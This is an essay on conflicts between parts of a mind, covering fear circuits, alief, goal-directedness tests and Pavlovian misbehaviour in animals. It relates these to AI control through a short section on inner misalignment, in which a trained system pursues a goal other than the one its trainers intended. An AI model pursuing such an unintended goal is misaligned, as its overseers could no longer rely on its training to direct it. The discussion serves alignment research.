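# Conflicts between the parts of one mind, and what they suggest about controlling AI systems

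## What it means for part of an agent to want something else

People often act against what they say they want. They go back to food they have sworn off, or recoil from things they know are harmless. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain many such lapses by dividing the mind into parts that can each influence action and sometimes conflict. Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, also study these conflicts. Brains are an older example of a problem that trained AI systems may share.

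Charles Darwin recorded an unusually clear case in his 1872 book on the expression of the emotions. At the Zoological Gardens, he put his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder, a venomous snake, determined not to jump back if it struck. When it struck, he jumped back a yard or two, even though he knew the glass was there. A past snakebite could not explain the jump, since he wrote that he had never experienced the danger.

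Darwin did not count the jump as a strict reflex, which he thought starts from a nerve at the body's surface and needs no help from the mind, as when something touches the eye and the lid closes. Flinching from a blow, however, depends on seeing it come. He added that people can hold still if they don't imagine the danger as imminent, but that reasoning that there is no danger is not enough.

A part of an agent here means a subsystem that can influence the agent's actions separately from the rest. It need not have goals. An endorsed goal is one that an agent states and would keep after reflection, and Darwin's was to hold still. We need evidence to tell whether any part of him had the opposing goal of getting away, though it is natural to describe him that way.

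### Three explanations of an inner conflict

Part of an agent may have a different goal from the rest and select actions that lead to an outcome the rest does not want. Or it may have the same goal but different information. Whatever made Darwin jump back may have been protecting him from snakebite, which he also wanted to avoid, without the information that glass stood in the way. Or the part may have no goal, only a fixed response, so that a fast-approaching shape triggers a backward jump regardless of what the jump achieves, much as a tap below the knee triggers a kick. Better information should settle a conflict caused by missing facts, but it will not change the behavior of a part that has a different goal. A fixed response has to be retrained, suppressed or kept away from its trigger.

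Purposeful-looking behaviour is weak evidence for a goal. Darwin repeats a report by the physiologist Pflüger about a decapitated frog. When a drop of acid is put on its thigh, the frog wipes the spot with the foot of the same leg. If that foot is cut off, the frog tries and fails for a while, then wipes the acid away with the other foot. The frog has no brain, yet it switches methods to reach what looks like a goal. To get better evidence of a goal, an experimenter has to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too.

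*Hierarchical Action Control* gives the definition that has guided this kind of experiment for some twenty years. An action is goal-directed if it is sensitive both to its causal link with its consequences and to the value of those consequences. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a test for each half of the definition. In contingency degradation, an animal learns to press a lever for a food pellet, and the experimenters then give it the same pellets whether or not it presses. The animal presses less because pressing no longer makes a difference. In devaluation, the animal learns two actions, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for a sugar solution, and then has free access to one of the foods until it is full. If it then neglects the action that leads to that food but keeps up the other, it is choosing based on what each action brings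 and how much it values that outcome at the moment.

*Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a version for people. Participants use a joystick to tilt a vending machine left or right and learn which tilt produces which outcome, until they can answer six questions about it in a row. The experimenters then tell them that one outcome is now worth fewer credits and let them tilt as they like, without showing them the results. The experimenters must hide the results because someone who saw the less valuable outcome could learn from that feedback to avoid it. Without feedback, participants will switch only if they remember what each tilt produces and consider what that outcome is now worth.

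A part with a different goal should pass these tests for the outcome it pursues. For example, a man who has given up chocolate might keep drifting to the cupboard that holds it. If he stops once he has eaten so much chocolate that he is sick of it, or if he drifts to another room after somebody moves the chocolate there, then something in him is pursuing chocolate. If he also keeps going when he fully knows why he gave it up, missing information is a poor explanation. But if he keeps opening a cupboard he knows is empty, a goal of getting chocolate explains little of what he does.

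The tests are much better at detecting goals than at detecting their absence. An animal can fail a devaluation test because it has forgotten which lever delivers which food, or because the meal meant to spoil its appetite didn't. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that researchers have no established positive test for a habit, a learned response that a cue triggers without the animal considering the outcome. They tried to develop one by training rats to make two responses, each with its own signal, for the same food. Devaluing the food did not reduce the responding, and each signal continued to bring out its own response. The second finding matters because showing that a response is fixed, whether learned or innate, requires evidence that a particular cue controls it as well as evidence that the outcome does not.

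One way to test whether parts of a mind conflict because they have different information is to supply the missing information. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* describes how fear researchers do this. People first learn from experience that one cue tends to precede a shock and another does not. The experimenter then tells them that the cues have swapped roles. The differences in sweating, heart rate and pupil width between the two cues can reverse immediately, before the person has felt a shock under the new arrangement. This suggests that even these largely involuntary responses can draw on what the person has just been told.

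However, such instructions do not seem to reach every part of the brain. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) compared people who received them with people who had to learn from the shocks alone. Both groups saw the same pairings of cues and shocks. Instructions altered learning in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that help to estimate how good or bad things are, but not in the amygdala, which has a large role in learning about threats. A simple explanation is that spoken facts do not reach the amygdala, or reach it too weakly to affect what it learns. The result gives no reason to think that the amygdala had an aim other than safety.

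So a part that doesn't respond to words may not have a fixed response. It may ignore everything the person hears and still change after a few direct experiences, which would mean it can learn, but only from a narrow source. The distinction is less clear in the extreme case. A part that can never take in the fact about the glass will behave, in front of the glass, exactly like a part with a built-in jump. Their behavior differs only when conditions change in other ways. For instance, if there is a drop behind the person and the safe move is to step sideways, only the part without the built-in jump might do so.

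For Darwin's jump, a different goal is the least likely of the three explanations, because he already wanted to stay out of a snake's reach. Different information fits better with his remark about the imagination, which suggests that he reacted to how imminent the danger seemed, and that knowing about the glass did little to change this. But a single jump cannot rule out a fixed response, and the choice between explanations depends partly on how the brain's defence circuits work.

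### Alief, a fourth description

The philosopher Tamar Gendler offers a term for cases like Darwin's in *Alief and Belief* (2008). Her first example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, some 4,000 feet above the floor. Visitors plainly believe that it will hold, or they would not step onto it, yet many hesitate, and one woman clung to the side and to a security guard's arm. Gendler proposes that alongside the belief that the walkway is safe, they have an alief, a bundle of linked associations that typically includes a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Here these are the look of a cliff, fear and an impulse to retreat. Her companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), describes an alief more loosely as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

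Gendler rules out more ordinary explanations. The visitors do not have a small doubt about the glass, because they do not step off the walkway feeling lucky. They have not forgotten that the glass is solid, or they would do something more drastic than hesitate. Gendler says she could cross such a bridge to rescue her child, completely certain of its strength, and would still shudder.

Gendler's most telling evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. Subjects watched sugar go into two bottles and chose which to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". They were then reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle labeled as cyanide. In a follow-up, the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were less reluctant, but still considerably so. It is hard to say that these subjects believed, or even imagined, that the bottle contained poison, when they had watched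 the sugar go in and the label read "not poison". Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off its associations and that the word "not" did nothing to stop them. Two phrases that a person knows to be equivalent can therefore produce different aliefs. People normally give up a belief when they learn it is false, whereas an alief changes as new experience forms new associations.

Of the three explanations, alief is closest to a fixed response, with a representation and a feeling attached. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, identifies two distinctive features. An alief is not held to a standard of accuracy as a belief is, and it can lead to behaviour without the help of a desire. The first feature separates it from a part with the same goal and different information, which should correct itself once it has the facts. The second separates it from a part with a different goal.

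Nagel also finds a difficulty with Gendler's account. Gendler holds that humans share aliefs with other animals, and she sets such a demanding standard for belief that other animals may have only aliefs. But a hungry animal and a full one behave differently even when they have the same information about a store of food. Gendler could say that hunger and fullness produce different aliefs, but then she needs a great many of them. Or she could say that desire strengthens or weakens an alief's effects, but then alief is less separate from desire. An animal that passes a devaluation test therefore seems to have something more than an alief.

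Eric Mandelbaum raises a different objection in *Against Alief*. If the content of an alief is a proposition, which can be true or false and can serve as a premise in reasoning, then an alief looks like an ordinary belief, and the person on the Skywalk simply holds two conflicting beliefs. If the content is instead only a string of associations, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", then it does not specify what to avoid. This is a problem for the cyanide experiment, where the drink stood in a separate glass and the subject had to connect the label with the sugar and the sugar with the drink. It seems less serious for the Skywalk, where the visitor can see the drop underfoot.

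If Mandelbaum is right about the bottles, one part of the person would be working from a false belief that the rest has rejected, so the case would be closer to different information than to a fixed response. Albahari (2014) takes what seems a sensible approach to such disputes. She keeps alief as a real category but uses it to explain less than Gendler does, and she looks for a principled way to match different analyses to different cases. A visitor who trembles on the glass and a professed anti-racist who treats people unequally may both be acting against what they affirm but need different explanations.

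### Reward, value and policy

Much of the research on these conflicts uses terms from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a learner improves by trial and error. For example, a mouse at a fork in a maze can turn left to reach one crumb of cheese or right to reach four. The reward is a number that scores what just happened, here the count of crumbs. The value of a situation or an action is the total reward the learner can expect to follow from it. The policy is the rule that links situations to actions, such as "at the fork, turn right nine times in ten". In reinforcement learning, rewards change the policy, often through estimated values.

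A common method moves each estimate part of the way towards what actually happened:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

With a learning rate of one half and a first estimate of zero, the mouse's estimate for the right branch rises to 2, then 3, then 3.5 over three trips. The difference in brackets, the prediction error, shrinks from 4 to 2 to 1 as the mouse comes to expect the cheese. The estimate for the left branch settles near 1, and the mouse comes to prefer the right.

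If we then feed the mouse until it wants no more cheese, the stored value of 3.5 does not change by itself, so a mouse that acts on stored values will still turn right. A mouse that predicts "cheese" and then checks how much it wants cheese now has no reason to turn right. Nobody could have told the two apart during training, which is why this experiment, called devaluation, is so useful.

The example also shows the difference between a reward and a goal. The reward is a signal that changes the learner. We can know the reward without knowing what goal the learner ends up pursuing, if it pursues one at all.

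### Inner misalignment, and why alignment researchers look at brains

Suppose a lamp hung over the right branch throughout training. A mouse that learned to seek the lamp would have collected as much cheese as one that learned to seek cheese, so the rewards could not have favoured either. If the lamp is then moved to the left branch, the lamp-seeking mouse will go left. This is an example of inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its trainers meant the training signal to teach. It differs from a mistake in the signal itself, such as rewarding the wrong branch.

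Bad behaviour alone does not show that part of an agent wants something else. If a trainer moves the cheese in a maze, a mouse that has only learned to turn right will miss it, and so will a mouse that wants the cheese but doesn't know it has moved. Neither mouse has acquired a rival goal, so diagnosing inner misalignment requires the same evidence as claiming that part of a person wants something else.

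Brains interest alignment researchers because a brain is a working example of a capable learner trained by simpler signals. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns a rich model of the world and plans with it, while simpler circuits beneath it supply training signals that direct it towards biologically useful ends. Anyone who builds an AI system with similar learning algorithms will also have to choose its training signals, and Byrnes wants to know beforehand which signals produce which goals and how the process goes wrong. He considers such a system plausible, maybe even likely, but says he is confused about many details of how the brain does this. The brain can also suggest what to look for in AI systems that learn in other ways, but the evidence has to come from studying those systems.

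## Fear of what the person knows is safe

Neuroscientists have made unusually good progress in understanding how brains detect and respond to threats, partly because the circuits work in similar ways across mammals. This makes fear a good case for studying why people react to things they know are harmless. The same sight can cause a flinch, a racing heart, a feeling of dread and a decision to walk away. These responses do not all depend on the same information, so knowing there is no danger affects some of them more than others.

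### From seeing a threat to deciding what to do

Suppose a dog lunges at a fence, and a passing walker jumps aside despite knowing the fence will hold. Signals from the walker's eyes and ears first reach the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *Wired to Connect* quotes an older account by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, in which the signals then take two routes to the amygdala. The direct route is fast but carries only a crude representation of the dog. The other route, through the cortex, is slower but carries more detail. The body can therefore start to react before the walker has worked out what is there, although researchers dispute how much the direct route contributes in humans.

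According to *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (LeDoux and Pine, 2016), signals then pass from the lateral part of the amygdala to its central part, which sets off reactions such as freezing and the bodily changes that support them. Another path runs through the basal part of the amygdala to the nucleus accumbens and controls actions such as avoidance. If the danger is uncertain, a nearby region called the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis becomes active, and the animal holds back and assesses the risk. The walker may also feel afraid and then decide to cross the road.

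Knowing about the fence can lower the walker's expectation of a bite before the dog appears, and it can guide what the walker does after the jump. It may also dampen the reaction itself. *The ecology of human fear* describes a path from part of the prefrontal cortex to a cluster of inhibitory cells that can quieten the central amygdala. Signals from a neighbouring prefrontal area have the opposite effect, so the cortex can also strengthen the reaction. But if the jump begins before the cortex has identified the dog, a thought prompted by seeing the dog, such as "it's behind the fence", will come too late to prevent the jump.

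However, slow thinking cannot be the whole explanation. The walker knew about the fence before the dog lunged, and Darwin knew about the glass before the puff adder struck. So either the knowledge did not reach the circuits that produced the jump, or it had too little effect on them.

*Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training* (Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues, 2020) shows how one piece of knowledge can affect two bodily responses differently. Participants learned that one of two faces tended to come with an electric shock. The experimenters then told one group that there would be no more shocks. They told a second group the same and removed the shock electrode. They told a third group nothing. Everyone then saw the faces 12 more times without a shock.

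In earlier studies, this kind of instruction often immediately eliminated the difference in sweating between the two cues. Wendt and colleagues also measured how hard people blinked at a sudden noise, because people startle more strongly when they are on the defensive. The first time the faces reappeared, people who had been told they were safe still blinked harder while a face was on the screen than they did between faces. Their startle fell to its final level by about the fourth trial, compared with the sixth for people who had been told nothing and the third for people who had also had the electrode removed. Part of that decline must come from people getting used to the noise. Even so, the instruction sped up the change without completing it, which a built-in response to the faces would not explain. Being told they are safe seems to partly reduce people's startle response, and the rest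 of the reduction seems to require direct experience.

### Whether the feeling of fear causes the reaction

LeDoux and Pine attribute the walker's feeling and the jump to different brain systems, and think it is a mistake to assume that one causes the other just because we call both "fear". In their two-system framework, circuits mostly beneath the cortex, including the amygdala, control defensive behaviour and the accompanying bodily changes, largely without consciousness. The feeling of fear comes from networks in the cortex that also support attention and working memory, the short-term store for keeping things in mind. The systems affect each other. For example, a pounding heart can change what a person attends to and so contribute to feeling afraid. LeDoux and Pine would keep the word "fear" for the feeling and call the rest defensive circuits and defensive behaviour.

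People can react to threats they have not consciously seen. When experimenters flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to notice it, amygdala activity rises and the body responds, yet people report no fear. The same happens when a threat appears on the blind side of people with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision on one side after brain damage. Some people with amygdala damage do not show the usual bodily reactions to threats but can still feel fear, panic and pain. Even in people with healthy brains, reported fear correlates poorly with bodily reactions and behaviour.

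The patients with amygdala damage are the most persuasive evidence here. Studies of unseen pictures rely on people's reports that they felt nothing, and people might not report a faint feeling. The patients report feeling fear, so fear can arise without a working amygdala. But this doesn't show that the cortex produces it. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that circuits beneath the cortex generate feelings of fear. *Affect before diagnosis* compares the two views and acknowledges that nobody can test Panksepp's claim directly, because researchers can measure behaviour and brain activity but not subjective experience. It also notes that LeDoux agrees with Panksepp that these circuits drive behaviour, so an explanation of why the walker jumped can leave the source of the feeling open.

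The framework changes how we should interpret the phrase "fear overrode my decision". If the walker means that a feeling took control of their legs, they are probably wrong, because defensive circuits can start a jump without any feeling. If they mean that something in their brain moved them despite their decision to keep walking, the framework supports them. If the walker feels shaky and chooses a different route home, they have made a decision, and the feeling was one of their reasons.

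If the framework is right, a drug could also calm defensive behaviour without making anyone feel better. LeDoux and Pine give the example of drugs that block the receptor for corticotropin-releasing hormone, which is involved in the stress response. These drugs reduce defensive behaviour in animals but do little for patients, even though they reach the receptor in humans. The framework predicts this result, though drugs that work in rats fail in people for many other reasons too.

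### Virtual heights and live snakes

Virtual reality lets researchers show a deadly drop to people standing on a laboratory floor. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) sent 160 volunteers up a virtual lift to a plank several hundred feet in the air. The plank lined up with a real one on the floor, five and a half metres long, less than 18 centimetres wide and one centimetre high. In each of 15 trials, people had 20 seconds to walk as far along it as they liked, or to stay where they were.

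Only eight people took the maximum risk on their first trial, by reaching the end of the plank or stepping off. People who said they were more afraid of heights in everyday life walked less far, with a standardised coefficient of −0.30, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In a separate group of 35, people rated points further along the plank as feeling riskier, though every point was a centimetre above the floor. Presumably no one expected to fall hundreds of feet, although they may have worried about stumbling or dreaded seeing a virtual fall. The study probably understates the effect of heights, because the researchers advised people with a severe fear of them not to take part.

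Over the 15 trials, people reported less anxiety and walked further. They presumably knew from the first trial that the floor was just beneath them, so the change probably came from repeatedly walking the plank without harm, not from learning that fact. But excitement also faded, and people whose anxiety or excitement fell faster tended to increase their risk faster, so some may have gone further because the start of the plank had become dull.

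Heights also affect how people stand. In *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress*, 42 people stood on an unstable surface while a virtual platform rose as high as 40 metres. Their distress, heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) increased, especially in people with a fear of heights. Those people also stood more rigidly, with fewer slow sways and more fast ones. The paper's explanation is that they relied more on vision for balance, and vision is less reliable at heights because there is little nearby to judge movement by. If so, this part of the reaction depends on what people see, which their beliefs about the laboratory floor do not change.

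In *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* (2025), Seppälä, Putkinen and colleagues exposed women who were afraid of snakes to a live constrictor and, for comparison, a house plant. In one part of the study, the experimenters made it clear that neither would touch them. The women's pupils still widened more when the snake was near their face or hand than when it was further away or when the plant was equally close. A live animal is a more realistic threat, but some of the women may not have fully trusted the experimenter or the snake, so this is weaker evidence than a reaction through solid glass.

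Another part of the same study shows that beliefs do matter. The researchers wanted 15 women to be as frightened as possible before a brain scan, so an experimenter asked a colleague, within the women's earshot, for hydrocortisone in case the snake bit. The researchers then secretly replaced the snake with a rubber one to spare the live snake the scan's radiation. Only one woman noticed, and fear stayed higher than in a scan without a snake. The others did not know that the object they feared was harmless.

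A third part of the study scanned the brains of 33 women, whose fear ratings averaged 4.59 with the snake and 0.33 with the plant. As fear rose, activity increased in the brainstem and in areas that prepare movement, but not in the amygdala. Seppälä and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of brain-scan studies of fear learning that also found no reliable amygdala activation. Scans can miss the activity of small groups of neurons, and the patients with amygdala damage still give reason to think that the amygdala matters for bodily reactions. But it looks more like one of several contributors to fear than the place where fear happens.

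### How much time the threat allows

As danger comes closer, different brain regions become active and people move less skilfully. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* reviews experiments by the neuroscientist Dean Mobbs and colleagues, in which people steered through a maze on a screen to escape a virtual predator and received real shocks if it caught them. While people were successfully avoiding the predator, their distress was low and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate options, was active. As it closed in, prefrontal activity fell and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region involved in flight and freezing, became active. When capture was near, people reported the most panic and made more steering errors, which helped the predator to catch them.

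*Neural activity associated with monitoring the oscillating threat value of a tarantula* (Mobbs, Yu and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar effect of distance with a spider. The 20 people in the analysis had no phobias, but their fear still increased as the tarantula came closer to their foot. *Human threat circuits* adds that activity in the periaqueductal grey also increased. In both the chase and spider experiments, the researchers gave people no fact that made them safe, so these results cannot show whether such a fact is harder to use at close range.

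An experiment by Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018), in *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, comes closer to answering this. A virtual predator crept towards a triangle that represented the participant, then suddenly attacked. The predator's colour indicated roughly how far away it would be when it attacked. People earned more money the longer they waited before fleeing, but if they were caught, they lost that trial's money and received either one shock or two. They learned before the trials which it would be. It makes sense to flee earlier when the penalty is two shocks.

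The 28 people did this only when the predator tended to attack late, which gave them more time to think. With predators that attacked early, the number of shocks made no detectable difference to when people fled. They may have had information they could not use under time pressure, but an early attack may also leave less room to adjust when to flee. Even with these predators, activity in the periaqueductal grey was higher when two shocks were at stake, so the information had some effect on the brain.

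*Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* reviews evidence that even very fast escapes can depend on the layout of the surroundings and on what the animal would give up by fleeing. It suggests that the brain may work out much of this in advance and store the results. If so, knowledge could affect a fast reaction without any thinking at the time, as long as it had already changed what was stored. A kennel worker who has watched dogs hit the same fence for months may stand still when a dog hits it, while a visitor who knows just as well that the fence is sound would jump.

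Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, exposed 59 people to 13 kinds of natural threat in virtual reality. Whether and when people fled depended on what the threat was, its likely path and how soon it would reach them. They changed where they were heading when their surroundings changed, and they could use unfamiliar actions to escape. A fixed response could not be this flexible. But an escape has several stages. Someone may start with an innate jump and then run for a door because it leads to safety, so evidence that the run is goal-directed does not show that the jump was.

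### Why fear returns after it has faded

If defensive circuits learn mainly from experience, repeated safe experiences should weaken their response to something that is no longer a threat. Researchers call this procedure extinction. In exposure therapy, which works in a similar way, a person who is afraid of dogs spends time with calm ones until the fear declines.

Under the simple learning rule from the previous section, this should cure the fear for good. Suppose a face has always preceded a shock, so the estimated chance of a shock is 1, and the learning rate is one half. The estimate falls to 0.5 after one safe trial, 0.25 after two, and about 0.0002 after 12. Each update overwrites the previous value, so no old fear is left to come back.

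Fear often returns after it has faded. It can recover simply because time has passed, or because the person meets the cue in a different place from where the fear faded. A single unexpected shock can also bring back fear of a cue that did not predict it. The standard explanation, which the psychologist Mark Bouton did much to develop, is that extinction usually leaves the old memory in place and adds a new one that competes with it. The cue now has two meanings, "shock" and "no shock", and the surroundings help to determine which one the person acts on. The newer memory is more closely tied to where and when the person learned it, so someone who has lost their fear of dogs in a clinic may be afraid of them again in the park. The anatomy also fits this explanation, since LeDoux and Pine describe extinction as involving signals from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus that regulate the amygdala.

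Wendt and colleagues tested whether fear returned 24 hours after participants had seen the faces without shocks. By the end of the first day, startle no longer differed between the faces in any of the three groups. The next day, the experimenters first showed the faces without attaching the electrode, so nobody could receive a shock. People still startled more at the face that had once preceded shocks than at the other, by about 1.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The effect was small, but it appeared without any new reason to be afraid. Attaching the electrode increased startle much more, though people then had good reason to expect a shock.

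Telling people on the first day that the shocks were over gave them no detectable protection against fear on the second. Repeating the message might help. Wendt and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who received safety information again just before the second day's test showed less return of fear, though the study measured only sweating. Recently heard information may help people act on the newer memory without strengthening that memory enough to last. So information can settle a conflict one day without preventing its return the next, even though the person still remembers what they were told.

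Citing earlier research, Wendt and colleagues report that about a third of patients may get no clinically relevant benefit from exposure-based treatment, and that another third may relapse within ten years. If the old fear is still there, the therapist's task is to make the new memory easy to retrieve wherever the patient meets the cue. The clinical psychologist Michelle Craske has championed this approach, which puts less weight on how far fear falls during a session. LeDoux and Pine list changes to therapy that include practising in several settings, adjusting the time between exposures and occasionally letting the feared outcome happen.

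Attempts to strengthen the new memory with drugs have been less successful. D-cycloserine, which helps extinction in animals, at first seemed a promising addition to therapy, but LeDoux and Pine report no overall benefit when researchers combined the first 21 studies. Mixing different measures may have hidden some effect, since a treatment could calm the body without changing how afraid someone feels. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* raises a related concern about extinction research in general. Patients usually seek help because of how they feel, which defensive circuits influence but don't determine, so a patient whose startle has returned to normal may still not feel better.

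### Is there an emotional brain beneath a rational one?

In Scientific American's *The ‘Fight or Flight’ Idea Misses the Beauty*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the picture all this can suggest, of an old animal brain that panics and a newer human one that reasons. In this picture, often known as the triune brain, evolution added a layer for emotion and then one for reason on top of a reptilian core. She points out that mammals did not evolve from reptiles, and that other mammals have the same kinds of neurons as humans, even in the cortex. There is also no single system devoted to emotion, and the cortex is not the home of rationality. Her case against the layers is strong. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, too, the fastest escapes involved the midcingulate cortex as well as the midbrain, which we would not expect if the brain were divided into a calm cortex and a frantic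 brainstem.

Barrett also doubts that brains have circuits dedicated to fighting and fleeing. Using a powerful scanner, her laboratory saw activity in the periaqueductal grey change while people merely compared letters on a screen. She thinks this region helps to regulate the heart, lungs and other organs all the time and works harder under threat. Her doubts also draw on the behaviour of free-roaming mice, which usually dart back and forth when they smell a predator, as if gathering information, instead of just freezing or running away.

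These findings show that the periaqueductal grey has roles beyond defence, but it could still produce defensive behaviour. Stimulation gives more direct evidence than scans, because researchers switch the region on and see what follows. Qi and colleagues cite animal experiments in which activating particular neurons there caused flight. *Human threat circuits* reports that electrically stimulating this region and part of the hypothalamus causes feelings of panic in humans. The mice were responding to a smell, which is an ambiguous sign of danger, so gathering more information made sense. They might behave differently if the predator pounced.

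Barrett argues that brains mainly predict instead of react. When a car swerves towards us, she says, the brain has already used past experience to predict what is coming and begun to prepare the flinch. If she is right, the walker jumped because their brain predicted a bite, and knowing about the fence did not correct that prediction. This is a version of the explanation from different information, and it fits the finding that both instructions and experience can change startle. The conflict remains, since the walker still jumps after deciding not to.

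In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) also rejects the idea of an inherited fear centre. He argues that humans inherited from other animals a circuit that detects danger and responds to it, while the cortex produces fear itself. Barrett's evidence is consistent with a more modest version of his claim about defence, in which some circuits can start defensive actions against a person's intentions, even if those circuits also have other functions.

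The cortex can also get the facts wrong. LeDoux and Pine note that language lets people represent dangers they have never faced, which can keep them safe but can also feed endless worry. When someone lies awake imagining a plane crash with no threat present, the groundless fear begins with thinking.

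## Innate responses that work against rewarded choices

A walker who jumps away from a dog behind a fence loses almost nothing by jumping, so we learn little from the jump about how hard it would be to suppress the response. Experimenters get better evidence by arranging for an innate response to leave an animal worse off and watching whether it stops responding that way. They have mostly used hungry animals, because food almost always makes them approach.

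Approaching food is a Pavlovian response, which is an innate action that an animal takes when it predicts something good or bad. Freezing and withdrawal are other examples. The animal learns the prediction but not the action. A dog that has learned that a bell comes before meat will salivate at the bell, although salivating does nothing to bring the meat. An instrumental action is one that an animal chooses because it has led, or seems likely to lead, to an outcome the animal wants. Pavlovian responses and instrumental actions usually coincide, since an animal that approaches food normally gets to eat it.

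### Pigeons that peck away their own food

In 1968, the psychologists Brown and Jenkins lit up a small disc, called a key, shortly before giving pigeons grain. The birds got the grain whatever they did. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of the 70 birds still pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, and most of them first did so between trials 20 and 40. Birds in control groups, for which the light did not come before food, did not reliably peck.

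In a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams, pecking a lit key turned off the light and cancelled the food for that trial, so a bird that never pecked would be fed every time. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) report in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that the birds pecked less than they do when food comes whether or not they peck, but most kept pecking and lost a large share of their food. Only one bird collected more than 90% of it.

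Pecking never produced food in this experiment, so the birds cannot have learned it as a way to get food. But whenever a bird held back, grain followed the light. This renewed the bird's prediction that the light would bring grain, and that prediction triggered the next peck.

Two more ordinary explanations are that the birds liked turning off the light, or that they never noticed that pecking lost them food. Schwartz, in *The Role of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement in the Maintenance of Keypecking*, tested the first by leaving the light on after a peck while still cancelling the food, and the pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials. To test the second, Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role of the Response-Reinforcer Contingency in Negative Automaintenance*, gave the same birds a red key that cancelled food when pecked and a white key that did not, and matched how often food followed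 each. The difference affected the birds' behaviour, but they still pecked the red key.

In another of the 1969 experiments, a second key lit up at the same time as the first, and pecking the second key had no effect. The pigeons came to peck mainly this harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles, the birds soon switched. Lesaint and colleagues show that this could happen without the birds knowing what their pecks did. Because food always followed a peck at the harmless key and never followed a peck at the other, a system that only learned how well each light predicted food would come to prefer the harmless key.

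Pecking may be more than one behaviour. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds of Key Peck in the Pigeon*, found that rewards changed how often pigeons made long pecks but not short ones. They suggest that short pecks come from the bird's normal way of feeding. If so, a count of all pecks mixes an innate response with one the bird can learn to give up.

Researchers still dispute how strong the effect is. In 2006, Sanabria and colleagues ran a slightly different version, in which the key stayed lit for a fixed period and food came only if the bird had not touched it. Their pigeons pecked much less, and the remaining pecks did not differ significantly from those that birds make when a light no longer predicts food. Under some conditions, then, many pigeons find it hard, though not impossible, to stop an action that has never brought them food.

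### Chicks that chase their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks in a runway where the food cup moved whenever they did. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction and twice as far. A chick that walked ten centimetres towards the cup ended up ten centimetres further from it, and could get the cup to catch up only by walking away from it. For the other half, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

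Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. The chicks that had to walk away succeeded on 35% of trials if only the cup moved, and on 22% if all their visible surroundings moved with it. The other chicks succeeded on 99% and 94%, respectively. When Hershberger turned the machinery off at the end, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so the unsuccessful chicks were able to walk to food.

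One chick largely solved the harder version of the problem, succeeding on 54 of its last 60 trials. It did so more by avoiding the sight of the food than by learning to resist it. It faced the side wall with its head up, sidestepped along the runway until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was directly in front of it, and then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it saw the cup and chased it away, as the other chicks did.

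Most of the chicks for which only the cup moved did worse with practice. All but one of them mastered the longest distance at some point, by heading for glitter tape that marked where they and the cup would meet. Then they began to turn towards the cup too soon.

Hershberger attributed this behaviour to how chicks walk rather than to a Pavlovian response. He thought that a chick walks by continually correcting what it sees, so if the cup is not getting closer, it keeps heading for the cup. In his runway, each correction made the error bigger. On this account, the chick can change its target but not the mechanism that moves it there. Researchers who cite the chicks as a case of Pavlovian approach think that the urge to go towards food is itself inflexible. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. In both, the chicks wanted the food and could see where it was, but had no way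 to act on the fact that approaching it did not work.

### Trained animals that stop doing their tricks

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes similar failures in a business that trained animals for exhibits, shops and television. The Brelands had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, using food as a reward. A raccoon readily learned to pick up a coin, but was slow to let go of it over a metal box. When it had to deposit two coins to get food, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing and dipping got worse over time, although they brought no food.

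Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and for weeks they did it quickly. Then pig after pig began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. One eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day. The Brelands recognised these actions as the species' natural ways of handling food. Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub it, which might take the shell off a crayfish.

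Making the pigs hungrier made the rooting worse, although the Brelands had first suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough. Unlike a reflex such as the knee jerk, the rooting responded to hunger. It seems to have become stronger as food became more valuable, as a goal-directed action should, but it persisted even though it only delayed the food, which a goal-directed action should not do.

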